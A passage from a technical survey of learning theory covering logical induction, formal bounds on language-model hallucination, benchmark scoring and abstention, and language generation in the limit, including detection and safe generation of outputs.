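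Iₙ has to rise gradually because a sharp threshold would make the statement false. Let φₙ be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 0.5". φₙ is false if the later price is 0.5 or more, so the inductor should give φₙ a probability near 0 conditional on such a price, and it does. The inductor therefore doesn't trust its later beliefs about sentences whose truth depends on exactly what those beliefs are.

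None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the inductor never becomes certain that T is consistent. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, the probability the inductor assigns to "T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. But the probability it assigns to "T is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor also gains confidence in the consistency of stronger systems, up to any computable length of proof, whereas proof-based agents could approve only weaker successors. An agent needs more than this to approve a successor, though, because a consistent system can prove false statements.

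### Why calibration on every program is harder

Panigrahy and Sharan's calibration condition applies to each program separately, and it forces a system never to answer "halts" about some program that almost certainly halts. The market's guarantee applies to sequences of programs. For example, let Gₙ be a program that computes the market's day-n price for "Gₙ halts", then halts if the price is below 0.5 and loops forever otherwise. This is the sentence of the previous example with p = 0.5, so the price tends to 0.5. Since each Gₙ either halts or doesn't, the price is wrong by about 0.5 for every large n. A tolerance of 0.25 on each program would rule this out. But the share of these programs that halt returns to about one half infinitely often, so the market is calibrated in the sense of its own theorem.

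If a reasoner's probability for every non-random program had to be within 0.25 of the truth, we could solve the halting problem by rounding that probability to 0 or 1. Over a sequence of programs, errors in one direction can offset errors in the other. Each Gₙ can force an error, but the errors can't keep going in the same direction. If the programs kept halting in a pattern that an efficient trader could detect, the trader would buy shares in "Gₙ halts". The price would rise to 0.5, and later programs in the sequence would not halt.

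The price of 0.5 doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular Gₙ halts. The market does better on programs that don't depend on its prices. If an efficient program lists programs that all halt, the price on day n of "the nth program halts" tends to 1, however long they take to run. If the listed programs all run forever, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0 for any computable f. This holds even if T can't prove that they run forever, but then the price of "it halts eventually" never falls to 0.

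### Convergence and running time

No algorithm can compute in general how long to wait for these prices to become accurate. Suppose one could give, for any sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ must exceed 1 − ε if T proves φ. We could then decide whether T proves φ by searching for a proof while also searching for a margin ε and a day, later than the one given for that margin, on which the price is at most 1 − ε. If φ has no proof, the second search eventually succeeds, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability for every sentence, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

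The guarantees for sequences are also asymptotic. A logical inductor could give absurd prices for the first trillion days and still satisfy the definition. The definition doesn't guarantee accurate prices on any finite set of important cases either. If an agent will face only ten irreversible decisions, the market could misprice the relevant sentence in all ten, because no trader can make unlimited profits from ten trades.

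The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test one set of prices, MarketMaker as described may have to check every combination of true and false for the sentences being traded, and 100 sentences have more than 10³⁰ combinations. It repeats this for other prices until it finds a set that works. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which is uncomputable but serves as a theoretical ideal. Some practical methods use the same central idea of combining many simple predictors. There is also no obvious way to direct the algorithm towards a question someone needs answered, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

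### From beliefs to decisions

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee good decisions. An agent choosing between two actions must estimate what would happen if it took each one. If the agent is a deterministic program that will choose the first, "the agent chooses the second" contradicts facts about its own code. A logical inductor eventually gives this sentence a probability of 0. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that it would reasonably estimate what would happen if the sentence were true, so the agent might reject the better action because of a bad estimate that it never tests.

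*Math for AI safety* suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. DupocBot treats an opponent as uncooperative unless it finds a proof of cooperation within its search limit. An agent with a logical inductor could instead assign a probability to its opponent cooperating and revise that probability as it learns more theorems. The agent would have this estimate while it searched for a proof, but would still need a rule for acting on it.

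Demski and colleagues return to the original problem of whether an agent would want to modify itself. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they choose the actions they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. In one version, the agent chooses its entire policy at once, and expected results depend only on the policy's behavior. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

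Their second result covers agents that choose one action at a time. Such an agent can get stuck with a worse policy. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of the first press, and it earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now. To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good individually. Under this assumption and the earlier one about expected results, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They concede that the agent's trust in itself comes directly from assuming, without justification, that it believes its own decisions are good.

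Both results measure success by the agent's own probabilities and goals. An agent with harmful goals could satisfy every assumption and would then have no reason to change those goals.

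## How often language models must state falsehoods

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict and produce text. It sometimes produces plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. A diagonal argument shows that every model errs on infinitely many inputs under some choice of correct answers. This doesn't set a minimum error rate in use, because infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. Facts that appear only once in the training data do set a minimum, but a model can avoid it by declining to answer.

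### A truth function that defeats the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a trained model as a program that always finishes and returns one string for every input string. A truth function f gives the only correct output for each input. During training, the model passes through a series of states, one for each number of examples seen. By their definition, the model hallucinates with respect to f if every state gives a wrong output for at least one input. They prove that for every computable model there is a computable f for which every state is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

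To construct f, we list the model's states as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all input strings as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We define f(sᵢ) as the first string in the list that none of the states h₀ to hᵢ returns on sᵢ. For example, to find f(s₂), we run h₀, h₁ and h₂ on s₂ and pick the first string that none of them returned. Every run finishes, so f is computable. Each state hᵢ is wrong on sᵢ and every later input.

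The construction works for any family of models that a program can list. Xu and colleagues note that all currently proposed language models run in polynomial time and so belong to such a family. All of them therefore err on the same f, although computing this f takes more than polynomial time.

Their definition counts "don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output. The truth function f also depends on the listed models, because the correct answer to each input is defined as something they don't output. A program that computes f makes no errors on it. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one, but the proof doesn't connect f with any question that people ask.

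### Infinitely many errors with a small total probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing one truth function on which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. This function can't be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that never errs on it. They object that the number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less than the probability of those inputs.

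Suppose that users send input s₀ with probability 1/2, s₁ with probability 1/4, s₂ with probability 1/8 and so on. A model that is wrong on s₂₀ and every later input makes infinitely many errors, but these inputs have a total probability of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The total falls below any chosen ε if the errors start late enough. The diagonal construction allows this, since it guarantees errors for state h₂₀ only from s₂₀ onwards.

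The main theorem of Suzuki and colleagues assumes that every input has at least one acceptable answer and that the training data consist of m inputs drawn independently from a probability distribution μ, each paired with an acceptable answer. They prove that there is a training algorithm for which the following holds for every choice of acceptable answers, every μ and all positive ε and δ. If m is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained model gives an unacceptable answer to a fresh input from μ with probability below ε. PAC learning uses the same form of guarantee.

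The required m depends on μ. To calculate it in advance, we need to know something about the length of the inputs, for example that at least 99.5 per cent of them have at most 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no algorithm can work without such information if the amount of data must be fixed in advance.

The algorithm in the proof simply memorises. It stores every training question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when the question comes up again, and returns an empty string for any other question. There are only finitely many strings of up to n characters, so with enough data the algorithm will have seen all of them except some with a small total probability. It is sufficient that

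m > (2K/ε) · ln(K/δ), with K = aⁿ⁺¹,

where a is the number of characters in the alphabet and n is a length that at most a share ε/2 of the inputs exceed. With 26 letters and a space, n = 20, and ε and δ both equal to 0.01, this comes to about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples. "Who painted Guernica" has 20 characters, so most real questions would need far more.

A better algorithm couldn't reduce this to a practical number without further assumptions. About 4.4 × 10²⁸ strings have at most 20 characters. If all are equally likely and the training data contain half that many examples, at least half of the strings never appear. If the answers follow no pattern, any algorithm will almost certainly be wrong on those strings. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that a useful guarantee would have to assume something about natural language.

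Some of their other assumptions are also unrealistic. They require every training answer to be acceptable, though they note that it is essentially enough if the most frequent answer to each question is. They also assume that training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions and that the right answers never change. But developers train mostly on text that nobody wrote as answers to users' questions, and users often ask about recent events.

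Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, they come from the data or the algorithm, not from the limit proved by the diagonal argument. This seems right, but their theorem doesn't give developers a practical way to remove the errors.

The memorising algorithm's hallucination rate also depends heavily on how abstention is treated. Suzuki and colleagues count its empty string as a hallucination unless that happens to be an acceptable answer. If the empty string counted as abstaining, the algorithm would never hallucinate, even after a single training example, but it would answer hardly any questions.

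### Facts that appear once in training

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on the error rate. They consider arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. The training data consist of n true statements drawn independently from some source. The model then produces statements without a prompt.

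Calibration here compares how often the model produces statements with how often they occur in the source. If the model is calibrated, the statements that it produces with probability one in a million each have an average probability of one in a million in the source, and the same holds for every other probability. Individual statements can still be more or less likely in the source than in the model. This requirement is weak, since even a model that produces all possible statements equally often, true or false, meets it.

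Suppose 20 per cent of the training statements report a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the remaining data no longer contain its fact. About 20 per cent of new statements from the source will therefore report unseen facts, which is known as the Good–Turing estimate. A calibrated model must produce unseen statements at least about as often as the source does. But the data don't show which unseen statements are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the unseen statements the model produces are false.

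The exact bound has three correction terms. With probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 3r/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

Here S is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, M measures miscalibration on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is an upper limit on the ratio of facts to falsehoods. The bound assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability in the source.

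If 200,000 of a million training statements report a fact that appears only once, S = 0.2. With a million falsehoods for every fact, a perfectly calibrated model (M = 0) and δ = 0.01, the ratio term is 0.0003 and the last term is 0.0062, so at least 19.3 per cent of the model's statements are false. If M were 0.05, the bound would fall to about 14 per cent.

Kalai and Vempala draw the training data from the same source against which they judge the model, although Suzuki and colleagues describe their result as one about training data that differ from the real world. The two theorems are compatible because they assume different amounts of data. With enough data to memorise nearly everything, hardly any facts would appear only once, and Kalai and Vempala's lower bound would disappear.

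The bound doesn't apply to every error that models make. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic, so there is no statistical reason for it to hallucinate sums. References to published articles tend to appear many times in the training data, in places such as CVs and indexes, so the bound for them should be low. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing invented court cases. If real cases also appear many times in the data, the invented ones must have some other cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

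Giving up calibration does not by itself remove the errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in the same framework a model, calibrated or not, hallucinates with high probability whenever it produces statements from outside its training data. Suppose that one unseen statement in a million is true and the model can't tell which from its training data. However it chooses among them, nearly all of its new statements will be false. More training data doesn't remove these errors if the model keeps producing new statements. The argument assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails for statements the model can work out, such as the sum of two numbers it has never seen together.

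### Generating and classifying

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that answer questions and can abstain. It starts from a classification problem in which a program must tell valid statements from errors. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training source, and half are picked uniformly at random from the set of plausible errors. Any language model can be used as the classifier by labelling a statement valid when the model would produce it with probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors.

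Let c be the share of test statements that this classifier gets wrong, and let V be the number of valid statements. Let D be the difference between the model's total probability for all statements above the threshold and the source's total probability for them. Then

error rate ≥ 2c − V/E − D.

The proof is short. Each half of the test counts equally, so 2c is the share of errors classified as valid plus the share of valid statements classified as errors.

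1. If a share q of all errors are above the threshold, there are qE of them, and the model produces each with probability above 1/E. They account for at least q of its output.
2. The source's total probability for statements at or below the threshold exceeds the model's by at most D. Valid statements account for at most V/E of the model's probability there, and the rest goes to errors.
3. Adding the two parts shows that 2c is at most the model's error rate plus V/E plus D.

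Suppose 20 per cent of valid statements give birthdays that never appeared in training. A classifier can do little better than reject every claim about these birthdays. It then misclassifies 20 per cent of the valid half, so c is 10 per cent and the inequality gives an error rate of about 20 per cent.

Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound gives no useful limit on errors about birthdays. Each person has only 364 wrong birthdays, so the term 3r/δ is 0.82 when δ = 0.01, and the bound is below zero. The newer paper proves that with 100 million training examples, of which 20 per cent concern a person whose birthday appears only once, there is a 99 per cent probability that a calibrated model errs on at least 18.0 per cent of questions. This bound is nearly the best possible, because an efficient algorithm produces a calibrated model that errs on at most 20.1 per cent.

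D tends to be small in a base model, which is trained only to predict text. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling these probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training would tend to make that change. Later training can make D larger. For example, OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test show good calibration in the base model and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

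A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, which increases D. A model that always answers "don't know" makes no errors, but if "don't know" is rare in the source, D is close to 1 and the bound is below zero. Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a program that answers using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and outputs "don't know" for everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The program's only loss is that its outputs no longer match how often statements occur in the source. A model that declines to guess a birthday could still report accurately how likely its best guess is to be right.

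### Why common scoring rules reward guessing

Models that can abstain still hallucinate after further training, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guessed 1,000 people's birthdays at random would score about 2.7 points on average and make about 997 false statements, whereas abstaining would score nothing. Guessing also has the higher expected score when a model uses a search engine and the search finds no answer.

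Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "don't know". They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination would not help much if the main tests still favour guessing. Arithmetic shows that guessing earns more points under these rules. Whether this keeps hallucinations common is less certain, because it depends on how strongly developers optimise for the benchmarks. *Nature* published a version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

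Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 50 per cent, a wrong answer costs one point, and at 90 per cent it costs nine. For 75 per cent the paper gives a penalty of two points, but its own formula gives three. Stating the threshold matters because a cautious model and a bold one could each be best under some hidden penalty. When the instructions state it, one model can adapt its answers to every threshold.

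### Error and abstention rates of models in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a widely used test from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, does penalise wrong answers. It has about 6,000 factual questions. Its index adds one point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, on a scale from −100 to 100. Subtracting the index from the percentage of correct answers gives the percentage of wrong ones, and the rest are unanswered. The last two columns below come from this calculation, so rounding may put them off by a point or so.

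| Model | Index | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 | 65 | 22 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 61 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 | 55 | 22 | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57 | 37 | 6 |

Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6 Astra highest, with an index of 44. Scores have risen quickly since the test began. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the best of the first 40 models scored 13 and only four scored above zero.

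The ranking of the models depends on the scoring rule. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest share of correct answers, 57 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for which Artificial Analysis reports 55 per cent, had a much higher index because it abstained more often and made fewer errors. A one-point deduction corresponds to a threshold of 50 per cent, and a three-point deduction to a threshold of 75 per cent. With the three-point deduction, all five models in the table would score below zero on the same answers, from about −1 for Claude Fable 5 to −54 for GPT-5.5. They might abstain more if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

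Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 73 per cent, although only 24 per cent of its responses are wrong. The lowest rate, 1 per cent, belongs to a small model called MiniCPM5-1B, which abstains on nearly every question that it doesn't answer correctly. The rate doesn't show how many questions a model can answer. None of these figures measures the error rate in ordinary use, where people ask different questions and models can often search the web.

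Tests of older models show more directly how abstaining reduces hallucination. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each correctly described 38.8 per cent of the people, places and other subjects they were asked about. Llama hallucinated on 30.0 per cent and Gemma on 58.7 per cent, because Llama abstained on about 31 per cent and Gemma on fewer than 3 per cent. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56 per cent, which made all three less useful.

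Ideally, a model would abstain only on questions that it would otherwise get wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested this with terms and names that don't exist. Across the six main models, the hallucination rate was 33.4 per cent when they were asked what a term meant and 16.2 per cent when they were asked whether it existed. So the models could often recognise an invented term when asked about it directly, but still define it when asked for its meaning. Individual rates ranged from 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3 per cent for Gemma 3. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones, so they appeared reliable partly because they answered fewer questions of any kind.

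## Producing valid text without identifying the language

Statistical bounds on false statements depend on how often facts appear in the training data. Another branch of learning theory assumes nothing about frequencies and lets an adversary choose the order in which a learner sees examples. The learner must eventually produce only valid new text. This is possible for a very wide range of languages, even when the learner can never identify the language.

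### Gold's game

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a game about learning a language from examples. A language here means any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements on some subject. The learner knows a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, L₁, L₂, L₃, … An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every string of K. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is K, and it succeeds if every guess is right from some point on. The learner sees only strings from K and gets no feedback on its guesses.

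Gold proved that for many simple collections no learner can always succeed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, show why with arithmetic progressions. Their argument also works for a smaller collection, whose candidates are the set Z of all integers and, for each n, the set Aₙ of integers from −n upwards. For example, A₂ contains −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on.

1. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner names A₀. If the learner never does, K is A₀ and the learner has failed.
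2. The adversary reveals −1 and continues with larger numbers until the learner names A₁. If the learner never does, K is A₁ and the learner has failed.
3. The adversary reveals −2, waits for the learner to name A₂, and so on.

If every stage ends, the adversary has listed all the integers, so K is Z. But the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often.

Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 which collections allow identification. Each language in the collection must have a finite set of its strings that no smaller language in the collection contains. Z has no such set, because any finite set of integers lies inside some Aₙ. Few collections meet this condition, and even the collection of regular languages, which machines with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, does not.

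### New strings instead of a name

Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't require the learner to name K. After each example the learner outputs a string, and from some point on every output must be a string of K that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. This is easy with the integers, because after seeing any number the learner can output a larger new one, which is valid whichever candidate K is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable collection, meaning any collection that can be written as a list.

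A learner can fail if it generates from the first candidate that fits the examples and moves on only when an example contradicts it. This happens when a candidate listed before K contains all of K and more. For example, if L₁ is all positive integers and K is the positive even numbers, no example ever contradicts L₁, so the learner may output odd numbers forever.

The algorithm instead looks for critical languages. A candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. At step t, the algorithm considers the first t candidates, takes the last critical one, and outputs the smallest string in that language that the adversary hasn't revealed.

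Suppose the list begins with L₁, all positive integers; L₂, the multiples of 3; L₃, the even numbers; L₄, the multiples of 4; and L₅, the integers above 7. K is L₃.

| Step | New example | Critical languages | Output | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | L₁ | 1 | No |
| 2 | 24 | L₁, L₂ | 3 | No |
| 3 | 8 | L₁, L₃ | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | L₁, L₃, L₄ | 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | L₁, L₃ | 2 | Yes |

At step 3 the number 8 rules out the multiples of 3. At step 4 the learner switches to the multiples of 4, which is the wrong guess for K but harmless, because they are all even. At step 5 the number 10 rules out the multiples of 4. L₅ fits all five examples, but it isn't critical because it contains odd numbers and so doesn't lie inside L₃.

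The outputs stay valid from step 3 onwards, for a reason that holds in general. Any candidate listed before K that lacks some string of K drops out when the adversary reveals that string. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so eventually all the remaining ones contain K, and K is critical from then on. By definition, any critical language further down the list is a subset of K. The last critical language is therefore K or a subset of K, so its strings are safe to output.

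No algorithm can check in general whether one infinite language lies inside another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm only needs to be able to ask whether a given string is in Lᵢ. It compares the candidates on the first m possible strings, and raises m until it finds a new string in the last candidate that looks critical on those strings. Raising m may show that this candidate isn't critical, in which case the algorithm falls back to an earlier one. It can do this at most t − 1 times at step t, so the search always ends.

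The guarantee is asymptotic, and the learner can't tell when it has stopped making mistakes. At step 3, the examples 12, 24 and 8 also fit the multiples of 4, so if K had been L₄, the output 2 would have been a mistake.

For a finite collection of candidate languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a number of examples after which every output is valid. It is one more than the largest number of strings shared by any group of candidates that have only finitely many strings in common. After that many examples, the candidates that still fit must have infinitely many strings in common. Identification has no such bound, even with two candidates. If one contains all strings and the other only those of even length, the adversary can show any number of even-length strings before showing an odd-length one.

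### How much of the language the output covers

A learner can satisfy this guarantee while outputting almost none of K. Suppose L₁ is all positive integers and, for n ≥ 2, Lₙ contains the numbers from 1 to n and all the powers of 2. If K is L₁ and the adversary lists 1, 2, 3 and so on, the last critical language at step t is always Lₜ, and the smallest new number in it is the next power of 2. The learner therefore outputs only the powers of 2 from 2 upwards, which make up 19 of the first million numbers.

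Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing with mode collapse, a fault in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. Early on, their algorithm draws on languages that are too large and produces invalid strings, which resembles hallucination. Later it produces only valid strings by drawing on languages that may be far too small.

Generation can become impossible again if the learner must cover the whole language. Suppose that at each step the learner must commit to the full set of strings it might output, and that this set and the examples together must eventually make up exactly K. Choosing the set then amounts to naming the language, so the adversary's strategy with the integers works again. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) and Charikar and Pabbaraju in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2025)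 studied several versions of this requirement. All are harder than plain generation, and some are as hard as identification.

Partial coverage is still possible. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei eventually outputs at least half of K for every countable collection. This means that, with the strings in a fixed order, the share of the first n strings of K that the algorithm ever outputs has a lower limit of at least one half as n grows. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it may not output strings that the adversary has already revealed, and the adversary can reveal half of K first.

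### Detecting false outputs

A developer might accept some invalid output if a second program could detect it. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) take K to be the true statements on some subject and G to be everything that a language model might output. A detector sees examples from K and can check whether any given string is in G. It must eventually settle, correctly, on whether G contains anything outside K. They prove that this is possible exactly for the collections of languages that a learner can identify in Gold's game.

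If a detector can identify K, it can check the strings of G against K one by one and report a hallucination when it finds one outside K. The integers show how detection fails when identification does. Let G be Z, so that the model hallucinates if K is some Aₙ but not if K is Z. The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector reports a hallucination, as it must if K is A₀. The adversary then lists −1 and continues upward until the next report, then does the same with −2, and so on. If every stage ends, K is Z and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

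Karbasi and colleagues also give an incorrect example, stating that no detector exists for the collection made up of the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Every language in this collection can be identified from the greatest common divisor of the examples revealed so far. If K is the multiples of 6, for instance, the greatest common divisor is 6 once the adversary has revealed 6, and it never changes after that. A detector therefore exists by their own theorem, which the mistake doesn't affect.

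The theorem concerns an infinite set of outputs. For a single statement, a detector can answer "false" until the statement appears among the examples, and it will be right from some point on. But this detector rejects every true statement it hasn't yet seen.

Labelled negative examples remove the obstacle. If the adversary must go through all possible strings and label each one as inside or outside K, a detector exists for every countable collection. It only has to report a hallucination once some string in G is labelled as outside K. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, in which people mark bad outputs. The proof requires every string to be labelled eventually, but human raters can label only a tiny sample. Until the detector reports a hallucination, its user also can't tell whether a bad string is still to come.

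### Leaving out a harmful part of the language

Some valid strings may be harmful, such as correct instructions for making a poison. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) therefore adds a second unknown language H, which contains the harmful strings and may overlap with K. The adversary reveals strings from both and labels each with the language it comes from. From some point on, the learner must output only new strings that are in K but not in H. If K has only finitely many safe strings, or none, the learner must eventually output only a special symbol that means it abstains.

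No learner can do this for every pair of collections, even if it knows K. Suppose K is the positive integers, and H contains all the negative integers and either the numbers from 1 to n, for some n, or all the positive integers. The adversary first reveals 1 and some negative numbers as harmful. If 1 is the only positive number in H, the learner must eventually output a number greater than 1. The adversary waits for it to do so, then reveals 2 as harmful, waits for a number greater than 2, reveals 3, and so on. If this continues forever, H contains all of K and the learner should have settled on abstaining, but it has output harmful numbers infinitely often.

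Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue for the stronger claim that any safe generator could be turned into an algorithm for identifying languages. They say this holds even for a lenient version of the task, in which the learner may output anything when K has only finitely many safe strings. Their argument has a gap, because it uses the safe generator only to find out which candidates lie inside which others, which isn't enough to identify K. With the integers, for example, the learner fails even when it is given the fact that Z contains every Aₙ.

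The lenient task is easy for that collection. If K and H are both chosen from Z and the Aₙ, K has infinitely many safe strings only when K is Z and H is some Aₙ. The learner can therefore always output a number lower than every number it has seen. So a collection can be impossible to identify and still allow the lenient form of safe generation.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues argue that being able to identify both K and H isn't enough for the strict task, because no algorithm can decide in general whether K contains a string outside H. Their proof uses two languages that differ by one string or by none, depending on whether some program halts, but this doesn't establish the conclusion because the learner should abstain in both cases. A different pair does support it. Let K be the positive integers, and let H contain the negative integers and every positive n except those for which a given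 program prints something at step n. Then K has infinitely many safe strings exactly when the program keeps printing forever, and no algorithm can decide this for every program, even in the limit.

An oracle that tells the learner whether one language is contained in another isn't enough on its own either. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove this with a diagonal argument, and the example with the positive integers also shows it, because the oracle's answers there are obvious. They note that the task becomes possible if the learner has the oracle and both languages are identifiable.

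The task is also possible without either kind of help if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner generates from a small candidate for K, as before, and avoids every string in a large candidate for H. It can choose the candidate for H using the strategy that failed for K, which is to stick with the first candidate that fits the examples. This candidate may always remain larger than H, but the only effect is that the learner also avoids some harmless strings. Without the condition on the candidates, a choice larger than H could rule out every string that the learner might output.

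The problem is also solvable when K contains only finitely many harmful strings. The adversary eventually reveals all of them, and the learner can then generate from K and avoid the strings it has seen labelled as harmful. Anastasopoulos and colleagues take this as a reason to define harm narrowly. However, a harmful text usually stays harmful when reworded, so a realistic K could easily contain infinitely many harmful strings.

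### The number of examples and the number of mistakes

The number of examples a learner needs can be enormous even for very simple languages. For example, two languages made of 0s and 1s might share every string of up to 40 characters, about 2.2 trillion in all. The first also contains all longer strings of only 0s, and the second all longer strings of only 1s. A machine with fewer than a hundred internal states can recognise either language. The adversary can begin by revealing all 2.2 trillion shared strings. If the learner then outputs a new string, the adversary can choose a language that doesn't contain it.

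Arenas and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Language Generation in the Limit*, show that an infeasible number of examples is needed for the regular languages and for the context-free languages, which allow nested structures such as matching brackets. The same is true of some much narrower families, such as the locally threshold testable languages, in which membership depends roughly on which short blocks of symbols occur and how often, counted up to a fixed limit. According to Anastasopoulos and colleagues, the number of examples may exceed any computable bound.

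In the example of 0s and 1s, a learner needs to make only one mistake. It can output shared strings for as long as any remain, and then guess. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, therefore count mistakes instead of asking when the last one occurs. For a finite collection of N languages, their algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is 19 for a million languages. It works as follows:

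1. Give every candidate a weight of 1.
2. Output the new string for which the candidates containing it have the greatest total weight.
3. When the next example arrives, set the weight of every candidate that lacks it to 0. Double the weight of every remaining candidate that lacks the string just output.

The total weight never rises. The learner chose its output over the string the adversary then revealed, so the candidates containing the output weighed at least as much as those containing the revealed string. This still holds without the candidates that contain both, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as it adds. Each mistake doubles the weight of K, which can't exceed the total of N. After M mistakes, 2^M is at most N, so M is at most log₂ N.

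For every N, some collection forces any algorithm to make at least this many mistakes, rounded down to a whole number. For finite collections, the algorithm that minimises mistakes also has the best possible guarantee on how early its last mistake occurs.

With an infinite list, the learner has to choose between making few mistakes and making its last mistake early. If the ith language starts with weight 1/i² and the algorithm doubles the number of languages it considers at each step, it makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes when K is the ith language, or at most 60 for the millionth language. But Kleinberg and colleagues construct a list on which any algorithm that matches the best earlier guarantee on when the last mistake occurs, up to a constant factor, must make about i mistakes on the ith language, or about a million for the millionth.

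### Mistakes that never stop

Panigrahi and colleagues let the learner make mistakes forever and limit only the long-run share of steps that are mistakes. This looser requirement isn't needed for countable collections, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes on them. It helps with some uncountable collections, which are too large to write as a list.

Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, give a simple example. They divide all strings into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more strings, and K may leave out at most one string from each block. A learner can draw its outputs from one block at a time, without repeating any, and move to a block twice as large each time the number of steps doubles. It makes at most one mistake per block, so at most 20 in the first million steps, and the share of mistakes tends to zero. But every block is finite,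 so any learner must keep moving to new ones, and K may leave out one of its outputs in each. No learner can therefore guarantee that its mistakes will stop.

Allowing a higher rate of mistakes lets learners succeed on still more collections. For every rate β above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection on which a learner can keep the share of mistakes down to β but no lower. They also construct one on which the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. On another collection, a learner can eventually stop making mistakes, but no learner can guarantee to cover more than a vanishing share of K, however many mistakes it is allowed.

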